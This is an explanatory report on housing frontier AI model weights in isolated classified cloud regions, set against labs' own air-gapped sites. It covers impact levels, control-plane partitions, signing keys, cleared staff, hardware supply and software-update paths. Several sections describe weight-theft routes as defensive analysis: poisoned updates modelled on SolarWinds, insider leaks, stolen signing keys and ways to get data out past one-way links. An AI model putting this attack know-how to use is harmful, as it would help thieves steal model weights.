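# Isolated government cloud regions as an alternative to on-premises air gaps for protecting AI model weights

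## What an isolated government cloud region is, and why an AI lab might want one

An isolated government cloud region is a group of data centers that a commercial cloud company runs for classified government work and keeps disconnected from the internet and from its ordinary cloud. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run such regions for the United States. Intelligence agencies and the armed forces rent computing in them much as a bank or a retailer does in the ordinary cloud. "Classified region" is a convenient short name, since each one is authorized for Secret or Top Secret work.

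These regions now also matter to frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The labs want to keep those models out of reach of state hackers, and they have roughly three places to put them. A lab can stay in a commercial cloud and tighten security there. It can build its own site and keep it disconnected from all outside networks. Or it can seek a place in a classified region, which looks faster because the buildings and guards already exist.

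### What there is to steal

An AI lab would use an isolated region to protect its model weights, the files of numbers that training produces from an enormous body of data. Anyone who copies the weights onto suitable chips can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, argues that the weights should be defended first because they hold the result of all the expensive work. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

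A lab can monitor how customers use its service and cut off those who abuse it, but it cannot do either with a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. Many safeguards are in the weights, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that ranked among the best of its day. The short public record is weak evidence that theft is rare, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States do steal secrets that other governments badly want to protect. The talk *AI companies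 are not on track to secure model weights* notes that China obtained many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, on whose intellectual property alone the United States had spent more than $50 billion.

A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so a lab can hope to notice or block a copy on its way out. But RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on a training method. An isolated site, whoever owns it, therefore protects weights much better than know-how.

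### The parts of a cloud

A cloud company groups its data centers into regions. Each region run by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, contains several Availability Zones, which AWS describes as separate facilities with redundant power and networking. A customer that spreads its work over several zones can keep going when one fails.

To load a model onto a hundred servers, an engineer at a lab sends a request to the control plane, the software that creates, configures and gives access to everything else in the cloud. The control plane starts the servers and attaches the storage that holds the model's weights. An attacker who controls the control plane can attach the same storage to a server of his own.

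The request goes through only if the cloud's identity system has verified who she is. She signs in once, perhaps with a password and a code from her phone, and receives a token, a small piece of data containing her name, her permissions and an expiry time. From then on, the storage service and the other services check the token and never receive her password. To prevent forgery, the identity system signs every token with a secret number called a signing key. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the key can make one, so a thief who steals the key can forge tokens that pass the check. In 2023 intruders used a stolen Microsoft key this way to get into government mailboxes.

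An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. One example is a computer in a locked room that has never joined a network and receives files only on disks somebody has inspected. An air gap makes a system less convenient to use, but it prevents a hacker abroad from connecting to it.

The choice between a rented region and a lab's own site depends on who is responsible for security. A lab that owns its site is responsible for all of it. On rented servers, the provider secures the buildings, the physical network, the storage and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical server among several customers), while the customer secures the operating systems and programs it installs. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the Pentagon's security rules for cloud services. According to its *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security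 Requirements Guide* (2025), written for the Pentagon offices that rent these services, the customer's system inherits both the provider's protections and the risk that remains after them. That risk includes weaknesses the customer can neither inspect nor change. The provider's own staff are one such risk, since some of them have administrative access to the machines.

### The ladder of separation

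Clouds for government work are ranked by security level, and the Pentagon numbers most of the levels. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) gives each cloud service an impact level based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would do. FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* explains that the numbering has gaps because DISA started with six levels and then dropped 1 and 3.

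| Rung | Data it may hold | Pentagon impact level | How users reach it | Amazon's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Public and low-sensitivity data | IL2 | Internet | Standard regions |
| Government community cloud | Sensitive unclassified data | IL4 and IL5 | Internet or private lines | GovCloud |
| Secret region | Classified data up to Secret | IL6 | Private links to Secret networks | Secret, Secret-West |
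| Top Secret region | Top Secret data | No official level; "IL7" in announcements | No internet connection | Top Secret-East, Top Secret-West |

The cloud tiers don't correspond exactly to the impact levels at the low end, because DISA also allows IL4 services on a public cloud if the provider can show strong separation in software.

A government community cloud is stricter than a commercial one mainly in who runs it and who shares it. AWS states in its GovCloud user guide that only its employees who are US citizens administer those regions. The guide also allows some non-government workloads, so a lab may be able to rent space there without a classified contract. Google Cloud also has an IL5 authorization, according to its *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, provided customers use Assured Workloads, a Google product that applies the required controls. It is not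 entirely clear how much physical separation IL5 requires. One passage of DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) accepts separation by software for all the unclassified levels. Another requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, with a note that the section it appears in is under review.

The big step is from IL5 to IL6. At IL6, DISA requires dedicated equipment in buildings approved for classified work, and a "closed self-contained environment" that includes the management systems (the control plane) as well as the customers' data. DISA expects the result to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial cloud, but does not regard it as "commercially available" because only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer it. The similarity is convenient for anyone who already knows the commercial product,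 but it also means that a flaw in the commercial software probably exists in the classified region too.

An IL6 region is less isolated than a lab might assume. DISA requires only software separation between different agencies' systems, so a lab's weights could sit on the same hardware as another tenant's programs unless the lab negotiated stronger separation. Users also connect from outside the region over approved private circuits, chiefly from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret information. The region is cut off from the internet but not from these users, whereas a lab's own air-gapped site could admit only the lab.

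In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put the AI of eight companies on its "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)" networks. The official release, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, does not define IL7 or make clear whether it covers Top Secret. (War Department is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes it as supporting "highly restricted data."

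The January 2025 edition of DISA's guide stops at IL6 and leaves everything above Secret to other policies. An early edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA cut it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). In another older edition, the Department of Defense noted that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved cloud services above Secret. A newer edition dates from December 2025, and it still has four levels according to the summary in *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026) by Knox Systems, a company that sells help with these authorizations. So "IL7" is best read as shorthand for Top Secret systems. A lab that hears the term from a provider won't find the requirements in DISA's guide, so it should ask which authority approved the region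 and under what rules. For its Top Secret regions, Amazon cites Intelligence Community Directive 503, under which the intelligence agencies authorize their own systems.

### How the classified regions came about

Amazon opened GovCloud, for unclassified work, in 2011, and in 2013 signed a contract with the CIA for a reported $600 million. Under that contract, Amazon essentially replicated its public cloud on secure premises for the 17 members of the intelligence community, according to Rama's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks*. That first Top Secret region went live in 2014. A Secret region followed in November 2017, open also to cleared agencies outside the intelligence community. In November 2020, the CIA chose five companies for its next cloud contract: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. When Amazon announced a second Top Secret region in December 2021,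 more than 1,000 miles from the first in northern Virginia, Microsoft was its only rival with Top Secret accreditation, according to Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data*. A year later, the Pentagon awarded its own joint cloud contract to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon added a second Secret region, Secret-West, in October 2025 (AWS, 2025). It opened that region to cleared defense contractors the following summer, according to Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*, and Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*. The newest entrant is CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI computing. It is working with the defense contractor Leidos to run its cloud in data centers accredited for intelligence work, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building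 a classified AI cloud for US spies*.

### The attacker a lab has to plan for

Impact levels classify data, so the field uses a scale from RAND to describe which attackers a cloud would stop. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five security levels to match five classes of attacker. SL1 keeps out amateurs. The talk *Security* describes SL2 as stopping professionals who take whatever is easy, and SL3 as stopping crime syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to stop the ordinary operations of capable state agencies, and SL5 is meant to stop those agencies when the lab is one of their top targets.

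*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a nonprofit task force with participants from the frontier labs, describes the SL5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can use infrastructure and secret access that their state has built up over decades. RAND's lead author, Nevo, judges in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that nobody can defend against such an attacker today while still making full use of a frontier model. His judgment covers every existing facility, which would include the classified regions. The labs' public commitments also fall well short of this standard. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some labs have promised to withstand crime syndicates and insiders, and others have promised nothing.

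IL6 is therefore not equivalent to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues plan to map one onto the other in a later version of their standard. Their draft also shows why a lab might consider a classified region. They want buildings modeled on the government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Such buildings take years to plan, and they are unsure whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government help. A classified region already has approved buildings and cleared staff.

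However, RAND's list of attacks includes digital access to air-gapped networks, so isolation alone is not enough. The list also includes theft through vendors with access to the customer's information, and a cloud provider becomes such a vendor when a lab moves into its region.

Some models also can't be kept behind an air gap. RAND assumed that frontier models have to be online, because customers reach them through the internet. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a lab that is close to automating its own research and whose best model earns more from work inside the company than from serving the public. An isolated region could suit such a model. If the lab also sells the model, it needs another copy of the weights on machines that customers can reach, and RAND's list also includes less secure copies of sensitive data.

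## How a classified region is kept separate from the rest of the cloud

A cloud company builds a classified region by making a smaller copy of its commercial cloud and disconnecting it from the original. The copy has its own buildings, machines, control plane and cleared staff. Its software still comes from engineers in the commercial business, and its chips probably come from the same factories. An attacker who cannot reach the region directly can try to get in through anything it still shares with the commercial cloud, so a lab needs to know how separate the region is at each layer.

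### Buildings

Microsoft says the data centers of Azure Government Top Secret, its cloud for Top Secret work, meet Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The Director of National Intelligence issued the directive in 2010 as the standard for places where people handle tightly restricted intelligence. Its technical specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing. Some sites also need shielding, because an eavesdropper outside could reconstruct data from the faint radio signals that computers give off. According to DCD, a data center trade publication, the requirements also include staffing checks. Thiergart and colleagues modeled the buildings in their SL5 draft on rules of this kind.

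DCD reported that Microsoft's other government clouds did not meet ICD 705, but *Introduction to Microsoft Azure Government Secret* (mark_serafine, 2021) lists the standard for the company's three Secret regions as well. The second account is probably more reliable because its writer worked at Microsoft.

The Pentagon's looser rule for Secret work, set by DISA, requires a facility approved to process data at that classification level, which need not be a whole building. A provider may put a Defense Department cloud in a locked room or cage inside a commercial data center, with cameras, intrusion alarms and a door system that logs every entry, though classified equipment may need extra protection. Amazon and Microsoft appear to go further. mark_serafine describes "exclusive datacenters" for Microsoft's classified cloud, and AWS promises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top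 Secret cloud. Neither company publishes site plans, so outsiders cannot tell whether a classified building stands on the same campus as commercial ones or shares their power supply.

Google and Oracle also sell isolated clouds that are installed in a building the customer provides. For Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, Google surveys the site and a hardware maker ships finished racks, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Oracle (2026) says its Oracle Cloud Isolated Region fits in as little as 12 square meters and promises to have it running in about a year. The customer or a partner is responsible for the building and its guards. These products are the best public evidence of how Google and Oracle isolate a cloud, although the regions Oracle operates for US agencies may differ.

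### Networks, and what "air-gapped" means

AWS calls its 2014 Top Secret region the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. Cloud companies use "air-gapped" loosely, to mean that a region has no connection to the internet or to their commercial cloud. Such a region can still connect to government networks. Oracle, for example, advertises "an air-gapped environment—directly connected to government networks."

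Customers connect to Secret regions mainly through SIPRNet, to which Azure Government Secret has a direct connection, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. The equivalent network for Top Secret work is the intelligence agencies' Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). Customers can also rent a private line. AWS offers dedicated connections from a customer's own network to its Secret regions, and a similar service for Top Secret.

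DISA allows commercial telephone and data companies to carry SIPRNet traffic outside government sites if it is encrypted with algorithms the National Security Agency has approved for the purpose. Senior officials with secure travel kits may also connect to SIPRNet over the internet, using encryption and an approved gateway. An eavesdropper on such a line would record only encrypted data. But separation on these connections depends on encryption equipment and gateways working properly, while a room with no outside line needs neither to stay separate.

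Public estimates put the number of SIPRNet users at hundreds of thousands or more, including soldiers, civilian officials and contractors. Some agencies reach the same regions through gateways from their own Secret networks. The regions are also gaining tenants, since cleared defense contractors can now build, test and run their own software in Amazon's Secret-West, as Mitchell reported.

A user on SIPRNet cannot open another tenant's files just by being on the network, because the region's identity system still requires credentials. But an attacker who controls a SIPRNet computer can try stolen passwords on, or look for flaws in, any service that accepts traffic from the network. Malware has reached such computers before. In 2008, an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East spread malicious code to both classified and unclassified Pentagon systems.

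DISA requires a checkpoint with firewalls and intrusion detection between SIPRNet and a cloud region to protect the government network from the cloud. DISA notes that the checkpoint does not protect applications in the cloud, and leaves that to each customer that builds its own virtual network. The lab itself would therefore have to block SIPRNet traffic to its servers. Its engineers would still need some kind of classified connection to do their work, because DISA's rules have customers manage their servers in a Secret region over SIPRNet.

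Cleared insiders can take classified material from these networks, as three leaks show. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from SIPRNet and carried them out on discs. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator for the National Security Agency, took 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's count. Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had access to JWICS and posted Top Secret reports to a Discord chat group until his arrest in 2023.

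Manning, Teixeira and Snowden had all passed the government's background checks. Manning and Teixeira mostly took documents that many users of their networks could read, and a lab could use ordinary permissions to keep such users away from its weights. Snowden's case is more worrying for a lab because he was an administrator, and a cloud region can't run without administrators. The size of the weights helps somewhat, since copying a single terabyte over a one-gigabit line takes more than two hours.

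### Control plane

Ordinary cloud regions depend on one another for some functions. AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, lists services whose control plane for all commercial regions is in us-east-1, the region in northern Virginia. One of them is AWS Organizations, which companies use to manage their accounts as a group. Creating a storage container in another commercial region also depends on us-east-1, where Amazon checks that the name isn't already taken. According to AWS's *Design approach*, billing and account management also span regions.

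A disconnected region cannot use a control plane in Virginia, so Amazon gives it a full set of control planes of its own. Amazon calls a group of regions that shares such a set a partition. According to AWS's *Partitions*, every region belongs to exactly one partition, and each partition has an independent instance of Identity and Access Management (IAM), Amazon's identity system. The commercial regions form one partition, the Chinese regions another, and GovCloud a third.

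Amazon does not list the classified regions there, but other evidence suggests that they are partitions too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a partition as a complete version of Amazon's software on its own hardware in its own data centers, and counts the intelligence community's cloud as a partition. Amazon's public programming tools also contain entries for partitions named aws-iso, for Top Secret, and aws-iso-b, for Secret. Prowler, which makes a tool that scans cloud accounts for security mistakes, warns that the tool has no built-in way to scan these partitions because they are cut off from the internet. Other security tools that a lab relies on may have the same limitation.

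Suppose an engineer at a lab has accounts in both the commercial cloud and a Secret region, and a thief steals her commercial credentials. The thief has no route to the Secret region from the internet. Even if an accomplice on SIPRNet sent a request using those credentials, the Secret region's IAM would refuse it, because the region is in a separate partition and its IAM has no record of the commercial account.

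Amazon's copying tools don't help the thief either. AWS's *Sovereign failover*, a guide for customers who work in several partitions, explains that automatic replication of stored files works only within a partition, as do Amazon's links between private networks in different regions. Each digital certificate that Amazon issues to a server to verify its identity also belongs to one partition. To get further, the thief needs credentials from inside the Secret region.

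Customers can weaken this boundary. AWS recommends that those who use several partitions have one central sign-in service for all of them, but an attacker who takes over that service can enter every partition. GovCloud has another link to the commercial cloud, since AWS requires customers to have a standard commercial account before they can open a GovCloud one. A lab that moves into a classified region would do well to give its staff a separate sign-in service there, with no link to the one they use for email.

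For Secret regions, DISA requires the provider to run a management network dedicated to classified work. Staff may use this network from another site, connecting over SIPRNet or an encrypted private link, so the guards at the data center do not see everyone who can control the machines inside.

Microsoft seems to have copied its control plane into its classified regions, as Amazon did. mark_serafine's list of services in Azure Government Secret includes Azure Resource Manager, which customers use to create and change everything else in Azure. Google describes this separation most explicitly. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*, the product uses a local control plane and never needs a connection to Google Cloud to manage its infrastructure.

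Amazon has published little about how accounts and billing work in its classified partitions. Usage figures have to leave a region before a provider can send an invoice. DISA permits providers to use customers' access and usage logs for billing, but the public descriptions of Amazon's regions do not explain what route these records take. A usage log is tiny compared with a model's weights, but a lab should ask about any regular outbound transfer.

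### Identity system and keys

A thief with the right signing key for the identity system can get past the boundary described above without stealing any employee's credentials.

Amazon says that each partition has an independent IAM, which implies separate signing keys. If the keys are separate, a key stolen from the commercial cloud would be useless in a classified region. According to mark_serafine, Microsoft's Azure Government Secret offers Azure Active Directory, as Microsoft's identity system was then called, and Azure Key Vault, which stores customers' keys. Since the region has no route to the internet, those services must be able to work without their commercial counterparts.

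Even if a region runs separately from the rest of the cloud, its signing keys may not have been separate from the start. A provider could generate a key in its commercial business and carry it into the region, or keep a backup copy outside. The software in the region could also accept tokens signed with a key from elsewhere, either by design or through a programming error. What Amazon and Microsoft have published about these regions doesn't rule this out. Neither company describes who generates the signing keys, where they are stored or which keys the region accepts, and the 2023 theft of a Microsoft key depended on details of this kind.

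Customers can control some of the encryption keys themselves. DISA expects customers to be able to encrypt stored data and to destroy it by deleting the key. Encryption protects a stored copy of the weights if someone steals a disk, but it offers less protection against the provider's administrators once the model is running.

### Operating staff

Only US citizens with clearances may operate a Secret region. Microsoft and Amazon say that cleared citizens run theirs. Azure's government clouds have their own personnel, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021).

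DISA bases the required background check on the damage a person could do. The minimum at IL6 is a Tier 3 investigation, the check for a Secret clearance. A person whose mistakes or misconduct could have government-wide or worldwide effects needs Tier 5, the check for Top Secret. However, if the provider grants administrators extra rights only when a task requires them, a supervisor with Tier 5 can oversee an administrator with Tier 3. Cleaners and maintenance workers need Tier 3 or an escort. The company itself also needs a clearance, which extends to its top managers.

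A lab would find it hard to match this vetting, since private employers can't order a federal background investigation simply because a job is sensitive. The checks are designed to find people who are likely to betray a trust, but Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all passed them. A clearance also doesn't determine who needs access to a lab's weights, and a provider's administrator with Top Secret clearance may have no reason to see them.

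In Oracle's design, the customer supplies the operators. Oracle estimates that an Isolated Region initially needs about 50 staff from the customer or a partner. Oracle trains them to the same standard as its own employees, and its engineers remain on call for problems the local staff cannot solve. This removes most of the provider's insiders from daily work, but the customer has to find and trust about 50 people to replace them.

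Amazon and Microsoft do not publish how many people can administer their classified regions, whether those people also work on the commercial cloud, or how much help the cleared operators get from uncleared engineers. When a complicated service fails, the engineer who wrote it often understands it best, and most people who write cloud software work in the commercial business. An operator can describe a fault to such an engineer without granting access to the region. But if the operator then types the commands the engineer recommends, the engineer is in effect working inside the region.

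### Hardware supply

A classified region's machines can be separate from the commercial cloud's and still come from the same supply chain. DISA expects a Secret region to be a close copy of the commercial cloud, so the region probably uses the same server designs and chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Amazon's own, whichever cloud they end up in.

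Someone who tampers with a server on its way to a data center can hide malicious code in its firmware, the software stored in the components themselves. Such code can survive when an administrator erases the disks and reinstalls everything else. Oracle designs and tests its own hardware for Isolated Regions and advertises a verifiable chain of custody from the factory to the customer's building. It also wipes and reinstalls the firmware every time it prepares a server for use. This helps against tampering during shipment if the new copy is clean, but it doesn't protect against a flaw in the chip.

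Google instead buys preassembled racks from established equipment makers for its air-gapped product, so the customer depends on those makers as well as on Google. Amazon does not let customers place their own hardware in its data centers (AWS, 2024), so they have no say in the equipment. A lab that owned its site could choose suppliers, inspect machines on arrival and destroy any it did not trust.

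Providers whose Secret clouds stand on Defense Department property may not reuse storage hardware at a lower classification and must sanitize old devices by National Security Agency rules. This reduces the chance that a lab's data leaves on a discarded disk. Amazon and Microsoft do not say publicly whether they buy servers for classified regions separately or inspect them more closely than commercial ones.

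### Software, and the way in for updates

A classified region has separate buildings, networks and control planes, but it runs software that the provider also uses in its commercial cloud. Microsoft built Azure Government Secret on the same principles and architecture as commercial Azure. Even Amazon's new European cloud, a partition for customers who want independence from the United States, runs code written by Amazon's engineers. According to ITPro's *What the new AWS European Sovereign Cloud means for enterprises*, Amazon promised staff in Europe "independent access to a replica of the source code" in case communications break down.

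Services reach the classified regions gradually. Azure Government Top Secret started with just over 60 services. In May 2025, AWS announced that DataSync, a tool for copying files between storage systems, had become available in its Secret region, although it had been sold commercially since 2018 (AWS, 2025). Every new service brings new code, and existing services need fixes for as long as they run.

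The providers describe only parts of the route that a fix takes, but the parts are consistent with each other. For example, a repair to the hypervisor, the software that separates the customers on a server, begins when an engineer in the commercial business changes the source code. A build system, a set of computers that turns source code into a runnable program, then produces the update. The provider signs the update so that anyone who installs it can verify where it came from, and would normally install it in the commercial cloud first.

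The update then has to cross into the region without a normal network connection. Oracle delivers its packages by hand or through a cross-domain solution, a device or service that passes approved data between networks at different classification levels. One common design is a one-way link, often called a diode. AWS describes one made from a single optical fiber with a light transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Another design, called a data guard, allows traffic in both directions but checks each transfer against a set of rules and blocks anything it does not recognize.

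Amazon's own transfer service, AWS Diode, carries files into its classified regions. It can carry compiled programs, which are hard for people to read. According to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), Amazon limited the service at the time to supporting the US government and its suppliers. Amazon does not say whether updates to its own cloud software travel the same way.

In Google's method, the customer downloads the software from Google Cloud on a computer with internet access, copies it to an external hard drive or thumb drive, and carries it to the isolated system. There, the customer computes a checksum, a short number derived from the file's contents, and compares it with the expected one, since any accidental change to the file would produce a different number. For a smaller, portable version of the product, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* describes using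 a laptop as the upgrade machine.

Inside the region, staff install the update through the control plane, which can spread it to thousands of machines. Oracle's customers deploy Oracle's packages with little manual work. Customers can also bring in their own software faster than before. Mohseni (2025) reports in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* that developers had often burned CDs by hand to move files between unclassified and classified systems. Since June 2025 they have been able to move files between DISA's IL5 and IL6 software workshops with Amazon's cross-domain service. AWS has also extended a program that helps other companies bring their products into its Secret and Top Secret clouds.

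An attacker can use this route without connecting to the region. The best-known poisoned update was to Orion, a network monitoring program made by SolarWinds. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company and planted a tool on its build system that replaced one source file with a backdoored version when the system compiled Orion. SolarWinds then signed the result as usual and sent it to customers from March 2020. About 18,000 of them installed it, and the attackers broke into nine federal agencies and around 100 companies before the security firm FireEye exposed the operation that December.

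The tampered SolarWinds update would have passed most of the checks on the way into a classified region. SolarWinds signed the file after the tampering, so the signature was genuine and a checksum would have matched. Virus scanners look mainly for known malicious code, and nobody identified this backdoor for months. Cleared staff would have installed the update because it came from a trusted supplier and looked normal. A very thorough inspection of the compiled code might have found the backdoor, but a large cloud receives far too much code to examine all of it that closely.

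The region would have stopped the next stage of the attack. The backdoor waited up to two weeks and then contacted a server on the internet, which the attackers used to choose their victims and send further commands. In a region with no internet connection, it would have received no reply. An attacker who wants a lab's weights must also get terabytes of data out, and a one-way diode into the region carries nothing back. The attacker therefore needs a second route, such as a bribed administrator, a compromised computer on SIPRNet or an outgoing transfer that nobody inspects closely.

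Malicious code can also do harm without commands from outside. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010, reached isolated machines on removable drives with its instructions already in its code. A malicious cloud update could likewise be programmed to weaken the encryption on stored files or create an administrator account for an accomplice on a certain date. Security Level 5 assumes an attacker with the years and money to arrange both the update and the accomplice.

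Updating less often gives attackers fewer chances to smuggle something in, and Oracle advertises infrequent patching for its isolated product. But delaying updates also creates risk, because once a provider fixes a flaw in its commercial cloud, attackers can sometimes work out the flaw by studying the fix. Until a classified region gets the same fix, it stays vulnerable to anyone who can reach it.

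A lab with its own air-gapped site would also have to import operating systems, chip drivers and firmware. But it could import far fewer programs, because it needs only the software to train or run its models, while Oracle puts more than 200 cloud services in an Isolated Region. The lab could also read the source code of the open-source parts and decide when to install new versions. In a rented region, the provider makes those choices for the layers below the customer's own software.

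### The layers compared

The table shows whether each layer is shared with the provider's commercial cloud, mainly for Amazon and Microsoft. "Partly shared" means the provider has separated the layer in only some respects.

| Layer | Relation to the commercial cloud | Where exposure remains |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Separate | Site plans are not public |
| Networks | Partly shared | No internet access, but commercial carriers may supply the lines, and many government users can connect |
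| Control plane | Separate | Staff may manage it from another site; billing route not public |
| Identity system | Separate | Customers can link accounts themselves |
| Signing keys | Not publicly known | Who generates them, where they are stored and which ones the region accepts |
| Operating staff | Partly shared | Cleared citizens run the region, but commercial engineers write its software |
| Servers and storage | Separate | Several tenants may share one machine |
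| Hardware supply | Not publicly known | Chips probably come from the same factories |
| Cloud software and updates | Shared | A flaw or backdoor in the commercial code can enter with an update |

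## Who may use a classified region, how much computing it holds and what it costs

To use a classified region, a lab must first join the National Industrial Security Program, through which the US government lets private companies handle classified information, and then bring work that belongs in such a region. A frontier lab with a defense contract could probably meet most of the conditions, though some would take a lot of time and leave it unable to use many of its researchers. Its ordinary commercial weights would not qualify as work that belongs there, because they are not classified.

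### A sponsor and a facility clearance

Under the program's federal regulation *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR), a company cannot apply for its own clearance. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and can do so only when the company needs access to classified information to take part in a contract or a bid. The need has to come from a government, so a lab's wish to protect its own weights doesn't qualify.

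Labs that signed the Pentagon's agreements in May 2026 already have a customer that could sponsor them. A lab with no government business would have to find a government customer to sponsor it, or persuade a cleared defense company that uses its models to do so.

The clearance, usually called a facility clearance, covers a company rather than a building. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the clearance would have to go to an American part of Google. The company's top manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats all need personal clearances. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) runs the process for most defense work. Contractors may not advertise their clearances, so outsiders can't easily tell which labs have one.

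DCSA can end a company's clearance once the company no longer needs access to classified information, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. A lab that moved its best model into a region because of one contract might therefore have to move out when the contract ended. If the weights had become classified by then, the government would decide what happened to the lab's copy.

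### Foreign investors

The government also checks whether foreigners could use their influence over a company to reach classified information. eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) sets no percentage of foreign ownership that disqualifies a company. DCSA weighs the size of the stake, the investor's home country and that country's record of espionage. It also considers other foreign ties, such as loans and income.

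The remedy depends on how much power the investor has. In an example from DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a British national owns 10% of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. The company's board can address this by passing a resolution that names him and certifies that he will have no access to classified information. If an investor has a board seat but not control, the company needs a stronger agreement that puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director. A foreign owner with control may have to accept minority representation on the board or transfer its voting rights to cleared US citizens.

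Several frontier labs have foreign investors, including SoftBank of Japan and MGX of Abu Dhabi in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic. These are minority stakes, so one of the milder remedies would probably be enough. Foreign income could be harder to deal with, because the labs sell to customers all over the world and the manual lists reducing or diversifying such income as a possible remedy. The rules may also tighten. In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed a further procurement rule, *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence (DFARS Case 2021-D011)* (Federal Register, 2026), and took comments on it until July 6.

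A lab could try to avoid some of this by putting its government work in an American subsidiary, since DCSA assesses parents and subsidiaries separately. But if DCSA decides the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. A subsidiary also does little to protect weights that the parent trained, because the parent's uncleared staff would have handled the originals.

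### Foreign staff

The citizenship condition would probably hurt a lab most, because many researchers at American labs are not US citizens. Under the eCFR manual, contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. DCSA can make an exception for someone with rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs, if no suitable citizen is readily available and a senior official at the contracting agency approves. The exception never covers Top Secret or intelligence information, so it might get a non-citizen into a Secret region but not a Top Secret one. A green card makes no difference, but naturalized citizens can apply like other citizens.

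Even for citizens, the manual limits clearance requests to the minimum number of employees that the contract requires, and it forbids companies to build up a "cache of cleared employees." A lab therefore could not get its whole research staff cleared in case some needed the region later.

If a lab's 40-person training team includes 15 foreign citizens and its model moves into a Secret region, those 15 can no longer log in to look at the weights or fix a failed training run. They can advise a cleared colleague who types the commands, much as a provider's uncleared engineers may advise its cleared operators. This is slow, and foreign staff still learn the ideas behind the model even though they can't access its files. The restriction does help security by reducing the number of people with access to the weights. But a lab with its own site could choose those people by their roles and records,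 and so keep a trusted non-citizen on the team.

### A room to connect from

A facility clearance doesn't by itself let a company keep classified material. DCSA must separately approve the company's storage, and a working area must meet rules on construction, locks and alarms. The lab's engineers can't connect to the region from their ordinary desks, so they would need a room that meets these rules and has an approved line to the region.

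AWS says that getting a room approved for Top Secret work traditionally takes more than three years, including construction, accreditation, equipment and network approval. It also cites research in which 44% of defense contractors named access to classified environments as their biggest challenge in working with the government.

Renting a secure room is faster than building one. Westway, a company that works with AWS, rents out rooms already connected to Amazon's Top Secret cloud. AWS says approved companies can get access in "weeks rather than years", while *Secure Cloud Connect*, Westway's sales listing, promises to cut the wait from "years to months". Months is the safer estimate for planning. The rooms are in Herndon and Chantilly, Virginia; St. Louis; and Aurora, Colorado, all far from the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. Westway's compliance help also assumes that the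 customer already has a classified contract with a sponsor, so renting only removes the need to build a room.

### Why ordinary weights don't qualify

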